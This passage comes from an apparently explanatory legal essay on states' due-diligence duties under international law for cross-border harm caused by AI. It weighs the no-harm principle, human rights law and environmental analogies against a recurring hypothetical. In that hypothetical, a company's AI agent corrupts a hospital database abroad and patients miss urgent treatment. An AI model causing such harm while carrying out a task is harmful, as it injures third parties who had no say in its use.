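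The no-harm principle suits these facts better. It covers lawful activities and applies even without a wrongdoer, and missed urgent treatment would probably count as significant harm. However, the International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles to physical uses of territory that have physical effects across a border. Coco and Dias reply that state practice extends to some other harms, such as lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. These harms are very different from a corrupted database, so B would do better to rely on the injuries to its patients. Coco and Dias also say that a state breaches the principle only if it fails to compensate the victim, which would mean that A could be careless and still comply by paying compensation.

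Harm without a wrongdoer is easiest to address under human rights law. As *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out, the European Court of Human Rights has held that even a natural disaster can trigger a state's duty to protect life. The obstacle is that the patients are across the border, in B. Here the paper relies on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which accepted that states can be responsible for significant damage abroad caused by activities in their territory. That court was discussing environmental damage, and the paper goes further than the court did when it claims that this reasoning "clearly" covers the development of AI.

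How much A must do depends on its capacity, though Coco and Dias would expect even a poorly equipped state to have a minimum of laws and institutions, and then to do what it reasonably can. If the company built its agent on a model from a developer in state C, A can suspend the company's service but cannot retrain the model, while C can require the developer to test it. The heaviest duties would therefore fall on the few countries that host the leading developers. The most important of these, the United States, is among the states that doubt the duty exists.

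### Other writers and the objections

The 2021 work's documented influence on debates about AI is mostly in Dias and Coco's own later writing. Others have reached similar conclusions, but often with different arguments. Marques, for instance, does not mention Dias or Coco.

The closest official parallel is the UN human rights office's 2026 report on AI, which CADE summarises in *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The office says states must regulate private developers and deployers. It recommends impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring in real use, and says states should forgo systems whose risks they cannot reduce. Much of this matches the proposals in *Handle with Care*, but the office bases it on human rights law alone, the part of the patchwork that critics find easiest to accept. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) also draws lessons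 from cyber policy, in this case for future talks on military AI.

The most detailed practice on due diligence comes from environmental law, where states also developed the impact assessments that Coco and Dias recommend. In the International Law Commission's work on due diligence, Oyarzábal warned that some elements of this practice may be too closely tied to one field to generalise, and that moving them elsewhere could distort them, a difficulty that also affects applying them to AI. He added that an earlier study group of the International Law Association had ended because it lacked a workable method of comparing fields.

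The comparison with pollution may nevertheless suit AI better than it suits hacking. Schondorf's contrast between a supervised power plant and a decentralised internet applies less to AI, because the companies that train the most capable models are few and easy to identify. A government can inspect them much as it inspects power plants. The comparison is weaker for models that anyone can download and for the many businesses that build agents on top of existing models.

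Some writers would rather create new arrangements than extend old duties. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, argues that the existing patchwork of AI standards can cause and worsen cross-border harm, and considers whether the UN could coordinate a response. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) outlines a global system of compensation for people whom AI injures. In the hospital case, such a system might pay the patients without proof of what state A knew. However, it would need lasting cooperation between rival governments, which the paper identifies as the main constraint.
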